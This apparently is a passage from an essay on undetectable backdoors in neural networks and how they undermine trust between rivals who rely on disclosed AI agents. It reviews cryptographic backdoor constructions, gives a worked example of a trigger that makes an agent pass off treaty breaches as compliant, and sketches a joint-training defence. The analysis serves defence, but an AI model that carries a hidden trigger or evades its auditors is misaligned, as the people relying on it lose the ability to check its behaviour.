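An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a comparable speed but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size produce the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Kalavasis and colleagues apply this to neural networks by translating a network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscating the circuit, and translating the result back into a network.

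Obfuscation alone isn't enough to hide a backdoor, because it only hides differences between networks that behave identically, and a backdoored network behaves differently from a clean one on inputs that contain the trigger. Cryptographers usually solve this kind of problem in two steps. The first step adds to the clean network a check that no input can pass. The network still behaves exactly as before, so obfuscation hides the addition. The second step creates the backdoor by replacing this check with one that the trigger passes, and one-way functions make it infeasible to tell the two checks apart. An auditor who can't detect either change can't tell the clean network from the backdoored one.

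Hiding a backdoor in a language model requires a further assumption. A trainer can hide a signature in the last digits of a numerical input, but text has no equivalent. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. The trigger could then be text that reads normally but contains a hidden signature.

They call their constructions "purely theoretical". Indistinguishability obfuscation is believed to exist, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resulting networks as far too inefficient for practical use. They also object that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them unlike the models developers normally train.

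A is disclosing its weights so that B can understand them, so B could refuse any network that A has obfuscated. A might have an innocent reason for obfuscating, since Kalavasis and colleagues point out that weights can reveal trade secrets and private training data. But if B accepts an obfuscated network for that reason, the theorem applies and B's audit can't rule out a backdoor.

### Image classifiers that somebody else has trained

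The Fourier-feature proof works because we know what distribution honestly drawn random numbers should follow. Nobody has a comparable description of the weights that ordinary training produces. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gets around this problem by adding random noise to an already trained image classifier.

One backdoor construction alters only the last layers of an image classifier, which turn a description of the image into a choice of category. The clean version of these layers contains only noise. The backdoored version also contains a faint signal along secret directions, each involving few coordinates. A small fixed change to the image activates this signal, which the altered layers carry forward until it selects the attacker's chosen category. Telling the two versions apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

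The argument depends on treating the noisy version as clean. Choudhary and colleagues reason that a detector must clear the noisy version if it makes the same predictions as the original classifier. They prove that the predictions agree wherever the original scores one category above the others by a wide enough margin, and in their experiments 97.2% to almost 100% of predictions agreed. But B doesn't have to accept their definition. If honest developers don't add this noise, B could reject every network that shows signs of it. The theorem doesn't rule out a test for the noise.

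The guarantee is also weaker than the one for signatures. An auditor's advantage over random guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem doesn't establish how fast.

Choudhary and colleagues tested three types of classifier on three sets of images. The table shows average results over ten runs for two of them, a convolutional network called ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. CIFAR-10 contains everyday objects and animals, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. The last column gives the share of triggered images that the classifier put in the attacker's category.

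| Images | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Trigger succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Three published detectors did little better than guessing. Their average advantage (the share of backdoored models they flagged minus the share of clean ones, ignoring the sign) was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. For ResNet-18, however, an auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could usually have told the backdoored version from the noisy clean one by running both on ordinary images. The clean version kept its accuracy of 86.8% on CIFAR-10, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow, but it shows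 how far a real network can be from that limit. The vision transformer showed no such accuracy gap on CIFAR-10.

### A backdoor that unlimited computation can't detect

An auditor with unlimited computing power could detect every backdoor described so far. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a construction that would stay hidden even from that auditor, although it covers only networks that satisfy three constraints.

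The first layer must multiply the n input numbers by a random matrix A that training never changes, producing m numbers, where m is smaller than n. An honest trainer draws the entries of A from a normal distribution. This requirement is somewhat realistic, because random compression roughly preserves the distances between data points and engineers already use it to shrink data.

The rest of the network, g, must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it can neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. In symbols, there are positive numbers α and β such that, for any two outputs u and v of the first layer,

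α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖.

The inputs must also be whole numbers within a fixed range, like pixel brightness values, because this makes it hard to find two different inputs that the compressing layer maps to the same output. Without this constraint, anyone could find such a pair with simple algebra.

The backdoor is a secret list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The dishonest trainer chooses z at random and then draws A in such a way that Az is extremely close to zero. For any input x,

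A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

So the first layer gives almost the same output for x and x + z, and g's outputs for the two can't differ by much. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair a collision. The trainer can make one for every input by adding z. Nothing else about training changes, including the data and the weight update rule.

Honestly trained networks contain collisions too. Suppose n is 1,000 and m is 50. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible lists of +1s and −1s. By Bogdanov and colleagues' formula, an honestly drawn matrix has on average about 150 billion lists that change all 50 outputs by less than 1/500,000 of the usual amount. These lists occur by chance, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one. An auditor with unlimited computation could find them all, but couldn't tell which one a dishonest trainer had planted.

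The backdoor still leaves a slight statistical trace, because the trainer chooses z first, which makes a matrix with twice as many suitable lists twice as likely to come out. If every matrix had the same number of suitable lists, the honest and dishonest distributions would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little between matrices, so the total variation distance between the distributions is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. In the example, √(m/n) is about 0.22. If the theorem's unspecified factors were equal to 1, even an auditor with unlimited computing power would correctly guess which distribution a matrix came from at most 61% of the time.

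They also found a simple test that comes close to this limit. It adds up the squares of the entries in the first layer. Forcing Az close to zero removes a little of the randomness from each row, so the total tends to be slightly low. In the example, the total averages 50,000 for an honest matrix and 49,950 for a dishonest one, but it typically varies by about 316 either way, so the test would be right about 53% of the time. It would become useful only if B could examine many networks from the same trainer, each with a separately drawn first layer. With 160 of them, the combined shortfall would be about twice the usual random variation in the combined total.

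### What the key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues express the key holder's advantage over everyone else as a ratio, the backdoor strength:

strength = (smallest output gap an efficient outsider can find) ÷ (largest output gap left when the key holder adds z).

The outsider may choose any pair of inputs, while the key holder must succeed on every input. For their networks the strength is at least roughly

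2^(n/m) ÷ (√(nm) × β/α).

The statistical hiding needs no unproven assumption, but this formula relies on the assumption that lattice problems are hard. A fast way to solve them would leave the backdoor just as hard to detect, but it might let outsiders find collisions as good as the key holder's. An outsider with unlimited computation can always find z, so the strength against that outsider is at most 1.

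With n = 1,000 and m = 50, the formula gives about 4,700 if the later layers preserve distances perfectly, which real layers don't. Bogdanov and colleagues use an activation function that can shrink differences a hundredfold, so two such layers are enough to push the guaranteed strength below 1. The guaranteed strength is large only when the first layer compresses heavily or the later layers distort very little.

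Their demonstration on real images falls outside that range. They trained a network whose first layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers, using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. Adding a scaled-up z visibly changed a picture of a boot, yet the network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than to another boot. For this network 2^(n/m) is only about 8, so the formula guarantees no advantage. The researchers present the demonstration as a proof of concept and leave the exact statistical distance for future work.

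In a separate test, Bogdanov and colleagues used single-layer networks with 100 inputs and compared the planted list with the best that three search algorithms could find. The planted list was better by a factor of about a billion. But to get this result they made Az so small that an honest matrix would almost certainly contain no comparable list, so an auditor with unlimited computing power who found one would know that somebody had planted it. They think it plausible that such a backdoor remains computationally undetectable, but they haven't proved it.

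They also criticize the Fourier-feature backdoor of 2022, whose strength is less than 1. An outsider can efficiently find changes that fool the network better than the key does, which they credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing. Measurements by Collins and colleagues are consistent with this criticism. A random fake key flipped 48.9% of the network's answers, so an outsider who tried a few random changes would probably find one that worked.

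If this criticism is right, the backdoor is less useful to A, but A's agent is no more trustworthy. If anyone can find inputs that make the agent break the treaty, A can too, but B can also find them and refuse to cooperate. A strength above 1 is more dangerous for B because the agent may withstand every attack B can devise and still break the treaty when A uses the key.

### A breach that looks like compliance

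The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues lets someone who knows it make a large change to an input while barely changing the output. Most research on fooling networks concerns small input changes that produce a very different output.

For example, suppose A and B agree in their treaty that none of A's 1,000 machines may keep more than 20 connections open to B's network. A's agent reads the number of connections on each machine and must shut down any machine that goes over the limit. B has tested the agent on every kind of breach it could think of, and the agent has caught them all.

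One day every machine has 18 connections open. A's engineers multiply z by 5 and add the result to these counts. About half the machines now have 23 connections and the rest have 13, so roughly 500 machines are in breach. But the first layer of the agent's network produces almost the same numbers as before, so the agent treats the record as compliant and does nothing.

A's control is limited even here, because the engineers chose z at random and so can't decide which machines go over the limit. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could hide stronger forms of control in the same way.

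The proof also doesn't fully cover an agent that must choose between two actions. Such an agent gives the same output for a vast number of different inputs, which violates the bi-Lipschitz constraint. The backdoor would remain statistically undetectable, because the backdoored and clean models differ only in the first layer. But the proof that outsiders can't find equally good collisions would no longer apply.

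### Detecting a backdoor without finding its trigger

An auditor may be able to detect a backdoor without being able to trigger it. This could happen with the signature construction if the auditor recognized the signature check in the weights. In related work from 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. An auditor can't find the triggers for these backdoors even with all the weights.

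If A's network had a frozen random first layer and B found a collision in it, A could truthfully reply that honestly trained networks contain collisions too. B would have no proof of cheating, so a treaty clause that punished planted backdoors would be almost impossible to enforce.

Many practical detectors don't make this distinction clearly. Neural Cleanse, one of the three that Choudhary and colleagues tested, searches for a small change that makes the network put images in one category, and flags the network if that change is unusually small. This can detect a backdoor that leaves an obvious shortcut, but not one whose trigger is infeasible to find. A flag is also weak evidence of a backdoor when clean networks have similar weaknesses.

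An honest A can't use the weights to prove that it doesn't know a list like z. It would need evidence about how the random numbers were chosen, which it could provide, for example, by drawing them jointly with B. Someone who does know z can prove it by revealing it, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that developers could use this to show who trained a network.

### How far this is from an ordinary language model

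The white-box proofs all require the honestly trained network to contain some randomness with a known distribution, because the dishonest trainer hides the secret in that randomness.

| Construction | Who can't detect it | What the honest network must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Anyone limited to queries | Any classifier |
| Fourier features and one-layer ReLU networks (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Anyone with the weights and limited computation | It uses random features from a known distribution |
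| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Anyone with the weights and limited computation | Its developer obfuscated it after training |
| Sparse signals (Choudhary and colleagues) | Anyone with the weights and limited computation, as layers grow | It is an image classifier with added random noise |
| Frozen first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Anyone with the weights, even with unlimited computation | Its first layer is random, its later layers are bi-Lipschitz and its inputs are whole numbers |

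A language model trained in the ordinary way doesn't fit any of the white-box rows. Its weights start as random numbers, but training changes every layer, and nobody can write down the distribution of the resulting weights. Its developer doesn't normally obfuscate it either. None of these papers, the latest from September 2026, proves that anyone can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in a frontier language model trained this way. A May 2026 construction that hides backdoors in the internal representations of image classifiers doesn't prove this either. Kalavasis and colleagues add the obfuscation step because they think white-box undetectable backdoors are unlikely to exist for arbitrary training methods.

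Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. That is sensible caution for language models, but their white-box theorems don't establish it. Language models have no known distribution of clean weights, so a dishonest A can't prove that a planted backdoor is undetectable, and B has no exact standard to check the weights against.

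## How much doubt a commitment can bear

An auditor who can't rule out a hidden backdoor may still be right to cooperate, if a working backdoor is unlikely enough. How unlikely it has to be depends on how much the auditor would lose if betrayed. But the rival decides whether to plant a backdoor, and it has more reason to do so when it expects the auditor to cooperate.

Suppose A and B swap roles. B has disclosed its agent's weights, B's engineers may hold a key, and A has to decide whether to cooperate.

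### What a trigger does to each cooperating program

The formal game gives B almost no way to trigger a backdoor. In the definition that Duclaux and colleagues use, a program's only input is the other player's program, so B can't send its agent a secret signal. A deployed agent also reads messages, files and measurements, and B can write some of these. The theorems about program games are still true, but they are about agents that B can't signal this way.

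Once B can reach its agent, the copy check doesn't protect A, because two copies of a network that B trained would pass the check. B could trigger its own agent to attack or A's copy to stand down, while A couldn't trigger either agent because it doesn't have the key.

DupocBot stays safe because it cooperates only if it can prove that B's agent will keep the treaty whatever message arrives. A backdoored agent won't, so no sound proof exists and DupocBot defects. But it also defects against any clean agent for which it can't find a proof. For some networks this is unavoidable. An efficient search that often found such proofs for clean networks would still find none for backdoored ones, so anyone could use it to tell the two apart, and the backdoor would not be white-box undetectable.

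The trigger fools the ε-grounded Fair Bot unless it simulates B's agent on the same triggered message. Duclaux and colleagues similarly argue that testing in general deters cheating only if the agent can't distinguish test inputs from real ones. A trigger that only B can produce lets the agent distinguish them perfectly.

### Changing an action without changing what the rival sees

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a theorem about players with "undetectable deviations", meaning that a player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent and takes whatever action the player wants. If both players can do this, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomization are those of the original game's equilibria without randomization. In the treaty game, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

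Cooperation fails in this game if even one player can deviate undetectably. If B can switch to an indistinguishable program that defects, B gains by doing so whatever A's program does. A then does best by defecting too.

A perfect backdoor would put B in this position and make disclosing the weights useless, but real backdoors are imperfect. The theorem requires A to see exactly the same thing before and after the switch, while cryptographic guarantees allow a small difference. The theorem also assumes that the switch takes no effort and always works, but planting a backdoor takes some effort and the backdoor may fail.

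### The break-even point

A worked example, constructed for the treaty game and not taken from a published model, shows how much these imperfections could help. Only B can cheat. Let R = 3 be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P = 1 the payoff from mutual defection, T = 5 the payoff from betraying a cooperator, and S = 0 the payoff from being betrayed.

Let q be the chance that B's agent contains a working backdoor, given everything A has learned from its audit. If A cooperates, it gets R with probability 1 − q and S with probability q. If A defects, B's agent foresees this and defects too, so A gets P. A should therefore cooperate if

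(1 − q)R + qS ≥ P, or equivalently q ≤ (R − P)/(R − S).

With the standard payoffs, the limit is 2/3. A can reasonably cooperate even when betrayal is more likely than not, because betrayal leaves A only 1 point worse off than mutual defection, while successful cooperation leaves it 2 points better off. If a betrayal would cripple A's networks for years, so that S is −97, the limit falls to 2/100, or 0.02.

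An audit helps A only by changing q, the probability A assigns to B's agent having a backdoor. Suppose q starts at 30%, and the audit catches half of all backdoors without ever flagging a clean agent. If B's agent passes, q falls to about 18%. With an audit that clean and backdoored agents are equally likely to pass, q would stay at 30%, no matter how thorough the audit was.

### B's choice sets the odds

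The 30% in that example was arbitrary. In practice, the starting probability depends on B's decision, which depends on what B expects A to do.

Suppose planting a backdoor lowers B's payoff by c = 0.2, which covers the work, any loss of performance and the risk that an engineer reveals it. Suppose also that A's audit can't distinguish clean agents from backdoored ones. If B expects A to cooperate, planting gives B 5 − 0.2 = 4.8, while staying clean gives it 3. So B plants, and A would be wrong to cooperate. If B expects A to defect, planting would only lower B's payoff by 0.2, so B stays clean, but then A should cooperate.

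Both sides therefore randomize in the only equilibrium. If A cooperates with probability x, B gets 1 + 2x on average by staying clean and 1 + 4x − 0.2 by planting. These payoffs are equal when x is 0.1. A is willing to randomize only when q is exactly 2/3. So B plants a backdoor two times out of three, and A cooperates one time in ten. Both sides keep the treaty only one time in thirty. A gets 1 on average, the same as if B had never disclosed anything.

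If the stakes rise so that betrayal leaves A with a payoff of −97, B plants a backdoor only 2% of the time, yet A still cooperates only 10% of the time. How often A cooperates depends on B's gain from betrayal and the payoff B gives up to plant a backdoor, neither of which has changed. So a low rate of backdoors among rivals' agents doesn't show that trusting them would be safe, since the rate may be low only because others rarely trust them.

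A could do slightly better by binding itself first. If A submits a program that cooperates just under 10% of the time, B has no reason to plant a backdoor, and A gets almost 1.2, still far below 3. The payoff B gives up to plant one, c, may also be much lower than 0.2, since Collins and colleagues needed no specialized software to plant theirs. If c were 0.02, A would cooperate only 1% of the time.

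### What would make planting unprofitable

Full cooperation returns if B prefers not to hide a backdoor in its weights even when it expects A to cooperate. Any one of the three changes in the table would be enough.

| What changes | General condition | In the treaty game with c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's audit catches backdoors and never flags a clean agent | Share caught ≥ (T − R − c)/(T − P) | At least 45% |
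| The backdoor sometimes stops working before B can use it | Chance of survival ≤ c/(T − R) | At most 10% |
| Betrayal becomes less rewarding | T − R ≤ c | A gain of at most 0.2 instead of 2 |

An audit can miss more than half of all backdoors and still deter B, because B loses the benefits of cooperation when A catches it and ends up with 1 instead of 3. If the backdoor merely stops working, the agent behaves like a clean one, so B still gets 3 and loses only the 0.2 it put into the backdoor. To deter B, destroying backdoors therefore has to work far more reliably than detecting them.

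Destroying backdoors can protect A even when it doesn't discourage B from planting them. Suppose half of all backdoors fail and B always plants one. B then betrays A half the time, so q is 50%. This is below 2/3, so A still does better by cooperating, and gets 1.5 on average. If betrayal left A with −97, A would cooperate only if at most 2% of backdoors survived, and at that survival rate B would not plant any.

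A detector that catches less than 45% of backdoors is useless to A. If it catches 30%, then in equilibrium A cooperates with a quarter of the agents that pass, and B plants a backdoor about 74% of the time. A still gets only 1 on average, while B gets 1.5, up from 1.2, so only B benefits from A's audit.

False alarms make deterrence harder. An audit that flags 20% of clean agents must catch 55% of backdoored ones to deter B, because B can now lose the benefits of cooperation even if it is honest. False alarms also give A a reason to ignore its audit. If B never plants a backdoor, every alarm is false and A would rather cooperate anyway, but B would start planting backdoors if it expected A to do that. A must therefore bind its program to defect after any alarm.

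With these figures, A must reject at least 80% of backdoored agents to deter B. If the backdoor is statistically undetectable, with a total variation distance of 0.1 between clean and backdoored models, no audit can flag backdoored agents more than 10 percentage points more often than clean ones. A would therefore have to reject at least 70% of clean agents too, and so cooperate with at most three honest rivals in ten.

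### Players who give themselves away

Philosophers and economists have long studied a human version of this problem. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that people do better if they are disposed to keep bargains with others who keep theirs. He assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character better than by guessing, though not perfectly. Someone who breaks agreements whenever it benefits them will then miss many of the bargains that a trustworthy person is offered.

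*If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) makes a similar point about blushing. A blush may expose a lie, but people who need a partner they can trust will prefer one who is known to blush. Frank's model explains how people could develop a conscience even if they started out caring only about themselves.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objected that it would be better to look trustworthy and cheat than to be trustworthy, but for the sake of argument he accepted Gauthier's claim that people are too translucent to get away with it. A hidden backdoor removes that safeguard, because it lets B present an agent that looks trustworthy under every inspection and cheats when B chooses. Parfit also argued that a disposition can be worth having even if it isn't rational to act on, though that matters less for a program because its rule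 is fixed.

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) show how the risk of a leak can deter a lawsuit. Each of two firms can sue the other for a small reward r, and a firm that is sued loses a larger amount p. Before a firm sues, its board discusses the plan, and with probability ε the other firm learns of it and sues too. Suing therefore gains r but has an expected loss of pε, so neither firm sues if pε > r. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

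The same reasoning gives a threshold leak probability of one half in the treaty game. If B's plan to defect leaks with probability ε, B expects 5 − 4ε from defecting, which is less than 3 when ε is above 0.5. The threshold in the planting game is slightly lower, at 45%, because planting also reduces B's payoff.

Halpern and Pass also asked which choices are consistent with rationality when each player believes that the others might respond to a change in that player's plan, and would stay rational if they did. They found that a choice is ruled out only if some alternative's worst outcome is better than that choice's best outcome, with the test then repeated on the choices that remain. In the treaty game, cooperation survives because its best payoff is 3 and defection's worst is 1, but defection survives too. Translucency therefore makes cooperation reasonable for players with the right beliefs,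 but doesn't guarantee that players will have those beliefs.

Those beliefs may also be mistaken. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) uses translucency to explain why people cooperate in anonymous one-off experiments. Suppose cooperating costs a player k and gives the other player b. The player thinks the other will cooperate with probability β, but would detect a decision to defect with probability α and then defect too. Cooperating is worth βb − k and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb, so cooperation is rational if αβb ≥ k. If b is three times k and β is 0.8, α must be at least about 0.42.

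People playing through computers can't see each other's faces, so the true α is close to zero. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where changes of plan often do show. They cite evidence that pictures of watching eyes make people give more and litter less. A developer that has planted a backdoor and understands the cryptography would not overestimate α in this way, so its α is the detection rate that A's audit can actually achieve.

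### Doubt from noise and doubt from a rival

Cooperation can survive a lot of uncertainty as long as neither agent controls that uncertainty. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each agent sees only one number measuring how different the two agents are. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets G if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets G + 1 and the other gets 0.

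Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent sees a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent cooperates if that number is no higher than its player's threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by G = 3, and one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. Its agent now defects 20% of the time, which gains the player 0.2. But the gap of 0.1 makes the other agent defect 10% of the time, which loses the first player 0.3. The first player ends up 0.1 worse off, even though the noise can be ten times as large as the gap.

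With a suitable measure of difference, this single number can support every outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff, just as full access to code can. This holds even when the number can only be 0 or 1. Randomly initialized neural networks usually ended up defecting against each other in this setting, but networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partly cooperative equilibria.

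This works because a player can't become less cooperative without increasing the measured difference. A backdoor can get around that if the measure compares weights, or behaviour on test messages, because a backdoored agent may look almost identical to a clean one and still act differently in the real interaction. To rule out B's backdoor, the measure would have to compare what the agents do on the message B actually sends.

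Duclaux and colleagues study partial information more broadly. In their model, a program receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, which they call the level of caution. They define transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes.

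The eight-program library was tested with information based on either how similarly programs behave or how similar their code is. At caution 0.5, full cooperation became possible at a transparency of 0.14 for behaviour and 0.07 for code. At caution 0.8, with information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at transparency 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. When programs required certainty, only full transparency was enough. These sharp thresholds depend on an assumption about the unsolved cases in proof length. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

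If betrayal gives A a payoff of −97, A needs to be 98% sure that B won't betray it, which is close to the strictest caution level in the experiments. The results are therefore much less encouraging for a treaty with such high stakes than they seem from the figures of 0.07 and 0.14.

The amount of information matters less than what it is about. Imagine 1,024 possible programs in 512 pairs. The two programs in each pair look alike but always take opposite actions. A signal that identifies the pair, but not the program within it, supplies nine of the ten bits needed to identify the program, so transparency is 0.9. But each player can still switch to the other program in a pair without being detected. By the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues, mutual defection is then the only outcome without randomization. Disclosed weights with an undetectable backdoor could likewise give A a vast amount of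 information about B's agent but almost none about whether it will cooperate.

### Repetition, reputation and punishment

So far B has had only one chance to betray A. Suppose instead that after each round there is a 90% chance of another. If A stops cooperating for good after a betrayal, B loses 2 in each later round. With nine later rounds expected, its expected loss is 18, far more than the usual gain of 2 from betrayal.

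But a backdoor lets B keep the treaty for years and use the key in the one round where betrayal gains it more than 18. Repetition also works only if A notices the breach. If A notices just one breach in ten, B's expected loss from a single betrayal falls to 1.8, so even the usual gain of 2 makes betrayal worthwhile. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues suits this kind of cheating because it makes a record of breaches look compliant.

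If B cheats, its reputation may suffer with outsiders as well as with A. Capraro and Halpern note that a player may worry about what its wider social group will think, and they expect this worry to have much the same effect as fear of retaliation. Reputation can restrain B only if outsiders can tell that B cheated. That may be hard if networks without backdoors have similar flaws, since B can call the failure an accident.

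Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes how trust might spread through a network of AI systems that can't all inspect one another. One system might trust a second because they share many components, and the second might trust a third because of their history together. The first could then deal with the third through the second. But doubt grows with each link. If each has an independent 10% chance of hiding a working backdoor, the chance that at least one of two links does is 19%, which is acceptable when the limit is 2/3 but not when it is 0.02. Shared components are also a doubtful basis for trust, since whoever trained them might hold a key that works on every system that uses them.

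A penalty can make up for a weak audit. Suppose B forfeits a deposit of 14 whenever A's audit reports a backdoor. If the audit has no false alarms, it has to catch only 10% of backdoors to deter B, instead of the 45% needed without the deposit. But if the audit flags clean and backdoored agents equally often, B is just as likely to lose the deposit either way. Increasing the deposit then does nothing to deter B from planting a backdoor, and only discourages honest rivals from taking part.

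Somebody also has to hold the deposit and decide when B loses it. Leskelä considers a central system, built jointly by the rival AIs, that would either punish defectors or only verify commitments. It would need far more computing power than any of the systems it judged, and Leskelä doubts that this would always be enough. Researchers still can't fully explain the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. Cryptographic backdoors make inspection even harder, because their designers can base them on mathematical problems that even a much more powerful inspector couldn't solve.

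## Training a successor together

In the proposals so far, A has to judge an agent that B trained alone. The two sides could instead train a successor together to carry out the treaty for both of them. A would then only have to make sure that B never had a chance to plant a backdoor, rather than find one in the finished weights.

### From trade to merger

*trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests. Dai argued that AIs could merge without lasting agency costs. They would build a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical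 measures of how much each AI values each outcome), then give it all their information and property.

The two AIs would only have to verify the new one while building it, which seemed to Dai much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. He also considered minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. They could all adopt a common goal if a trusted third party enforced and verified the change, but this might stall once only two groups remained, as is already the case with A and B, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

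Participants in a 2009 online discussion called the necessary technology "secure joint construction". One argued that disclosure also requires it, because an AI could prove its code to a stranger only by rebuilding itself from scratch while the stranger watched. Another asked for a formal example, with programs simple enough to write in Python, because mistakes are hard to notice in informal arguments.

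The reply described a game with a construction service. Each player gives the service a program, and the service builds one machine for each different program it receives. Each player then decides whether to hand its resources to the machine that runs its program. Each machine moves for the players that handed it their resources, and the other players move for themselves.

In the treaty game, suppose A and B submit the same program, which cooperates if both sides have handed over their resources and defects otherwise. If both hand them over, the machine cooperates for both and each gets 3. If B withholds its resources, the machine defects on A's behalf and B gets at most 1. B also gets at most 1 by submitting a different program, because A's machine then never receives both sides' resources. The same is true for A, so neither side can gain by deviating.

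This formal example avoids the hardest part by assuming that the service is honest and that both players understand the program they submit. It also still compares programs for equality, although the request was meant to rule that out. For a trained network, A and B would have to submit a training recipe, and they couldn't learn everything about the resulting agent from reading the recipe.

Later writers called the idea a "value handshake". Clifton uses the term for an arrangement in which AIs commit to a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. The two sides give up less than in Dai's merger, since they can keep whatever the treaty doesn't cover.

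### A protocol for two rivals

The steps below combine these proposals with standard cryptographic tools. They are a sketch, not a published protocol.

1. **Agree on the goal.** A and B write down what the successor must do, including how it should treat a side that withdraws.
2. **Fix the recipe.** They agree on the network's architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers), the training code and every training document. Each side keeps a hash of the whole package, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
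3. **Draw the random numbers.** They toss coins to produce a seed. The agreed code uses the seed to generate the initial weights, the order of the data and every other random choice.
4. **Train under mutual observation.** Each side runs or checks the training, and they compare fingerprints of the weights at regular intervals.
5. **Hand over resources in stages.** If each side has 100 systems to hand over, they can take turns handing over one at a time. A side that stops early is then at most one system ahead.
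6. **Retire the parents.** Both sides cut off their old agents' access to the systems. Neither can prove that it has deleted every copy of a file, so removing access matters more than deletion.

### Tossing coins with a rival

To toss one coin, A and B each choose 0 or 1. The result is 0 if their choices match and 1 if they don't. If A chooses at random, the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever B chooses. So one honest party is enough to make the coin fair, provided neither party can see the other's choice before making its own.

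To prevent either side from choosing after seeing the other's choice, each first sends a commitment, a hash of its choice together with its name and a long random number. The hash hides the choice and prevents the sender from changing it later. Once both commitments have arrived, the two sides reveal what they hashed. The random number stops B from discovering A's choice by hashing both possibilities. The name stops B from copying A's commitment and later repeating A's choice, which would make the result 0 every time. After 256 tosses they have a 256-bit seed, which a standard generator can expand into as many random numbers as training needs.

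A and B must fix the data before the toss. If B knew the seed while still choosing documents, it would know the successor's initial weights. It could then privately train copies on many candidate data sets and submit the data set whose flaws suited it best. A and B must also fix the architecture and the code before the toss, for the same reason.

A side that learns the result of the toss first can cheat. If A reveals first, B can work out the result and, if B dislikes it, claim that its connection failed and ask for another toss. With one free restart, B gets the side it wants 75% of the time, and with three restarts about 94%. Counting a missing choice as 0 is worse, because B could commit to 1, wait for A to reveal, and then get the result it prefers by either revealing or staying silent.

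B would be less tempted to stay silent if it lost a deposit by doing so, but the two sides would have to find someone to hold the deposit. A deadline of a few seconds also helps, because B would need a full training run to learn how a seed affects the successor.

Restarts wouldn't help B plant the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because B would have to choose its secret list first and then wait for a random first layer on which the list worked. With 1,000 inputs and 50 outputs, the chance of that is roughly 1 in 10²⁹⁰ per toss, based on the figures given earlier. But one restart is valuable when a single coin settles something that both sides care about.

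### What fair coins rule out

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this kind of remedy. They say that anyone verifying the training must also secure its random numbers, because their white-box backdoors tamper only with those. The verifier could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them with a coin-flipping protocol.

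They caution that proving training ran correctly takes considerably more work than running it. Their more serious reservation is that the approach protects only a client that knows which training procedure it wants and lacks only the computing power to run it. A client that relies on the trainer's expertise is much harder to protect.

Fair coins should prevent every backdoor that a dishonest trainer plants only through the random draw, including the Fourier-feature, ReLU and frozen-first-layer constructions. This is an inference from these papers, none of which states it as a theorem. If A chooses its share of the coins honestly, B has no secret list or direction to exploit. The network may still have inputs that fool it, but B has no advantage in finding them. The backdoors based on signatures and obfuscation change the network itself, so A has to exclude them by checking the code and watching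 the training.

The successor might still misbehave, because nobody can yet verify that a trained network will pursue the goal its makers agreed on. But a fault that neither side planted or knows how to trigger threatens both, so it is easier to tolerate than a backdoor known only to the rival.

This protection depends on training from scratch. If A and B save money by starting from a model that B has already trained, the coin toss comes too late to prevent B from planting a backdoor in that model.

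### Poison in the agreed data

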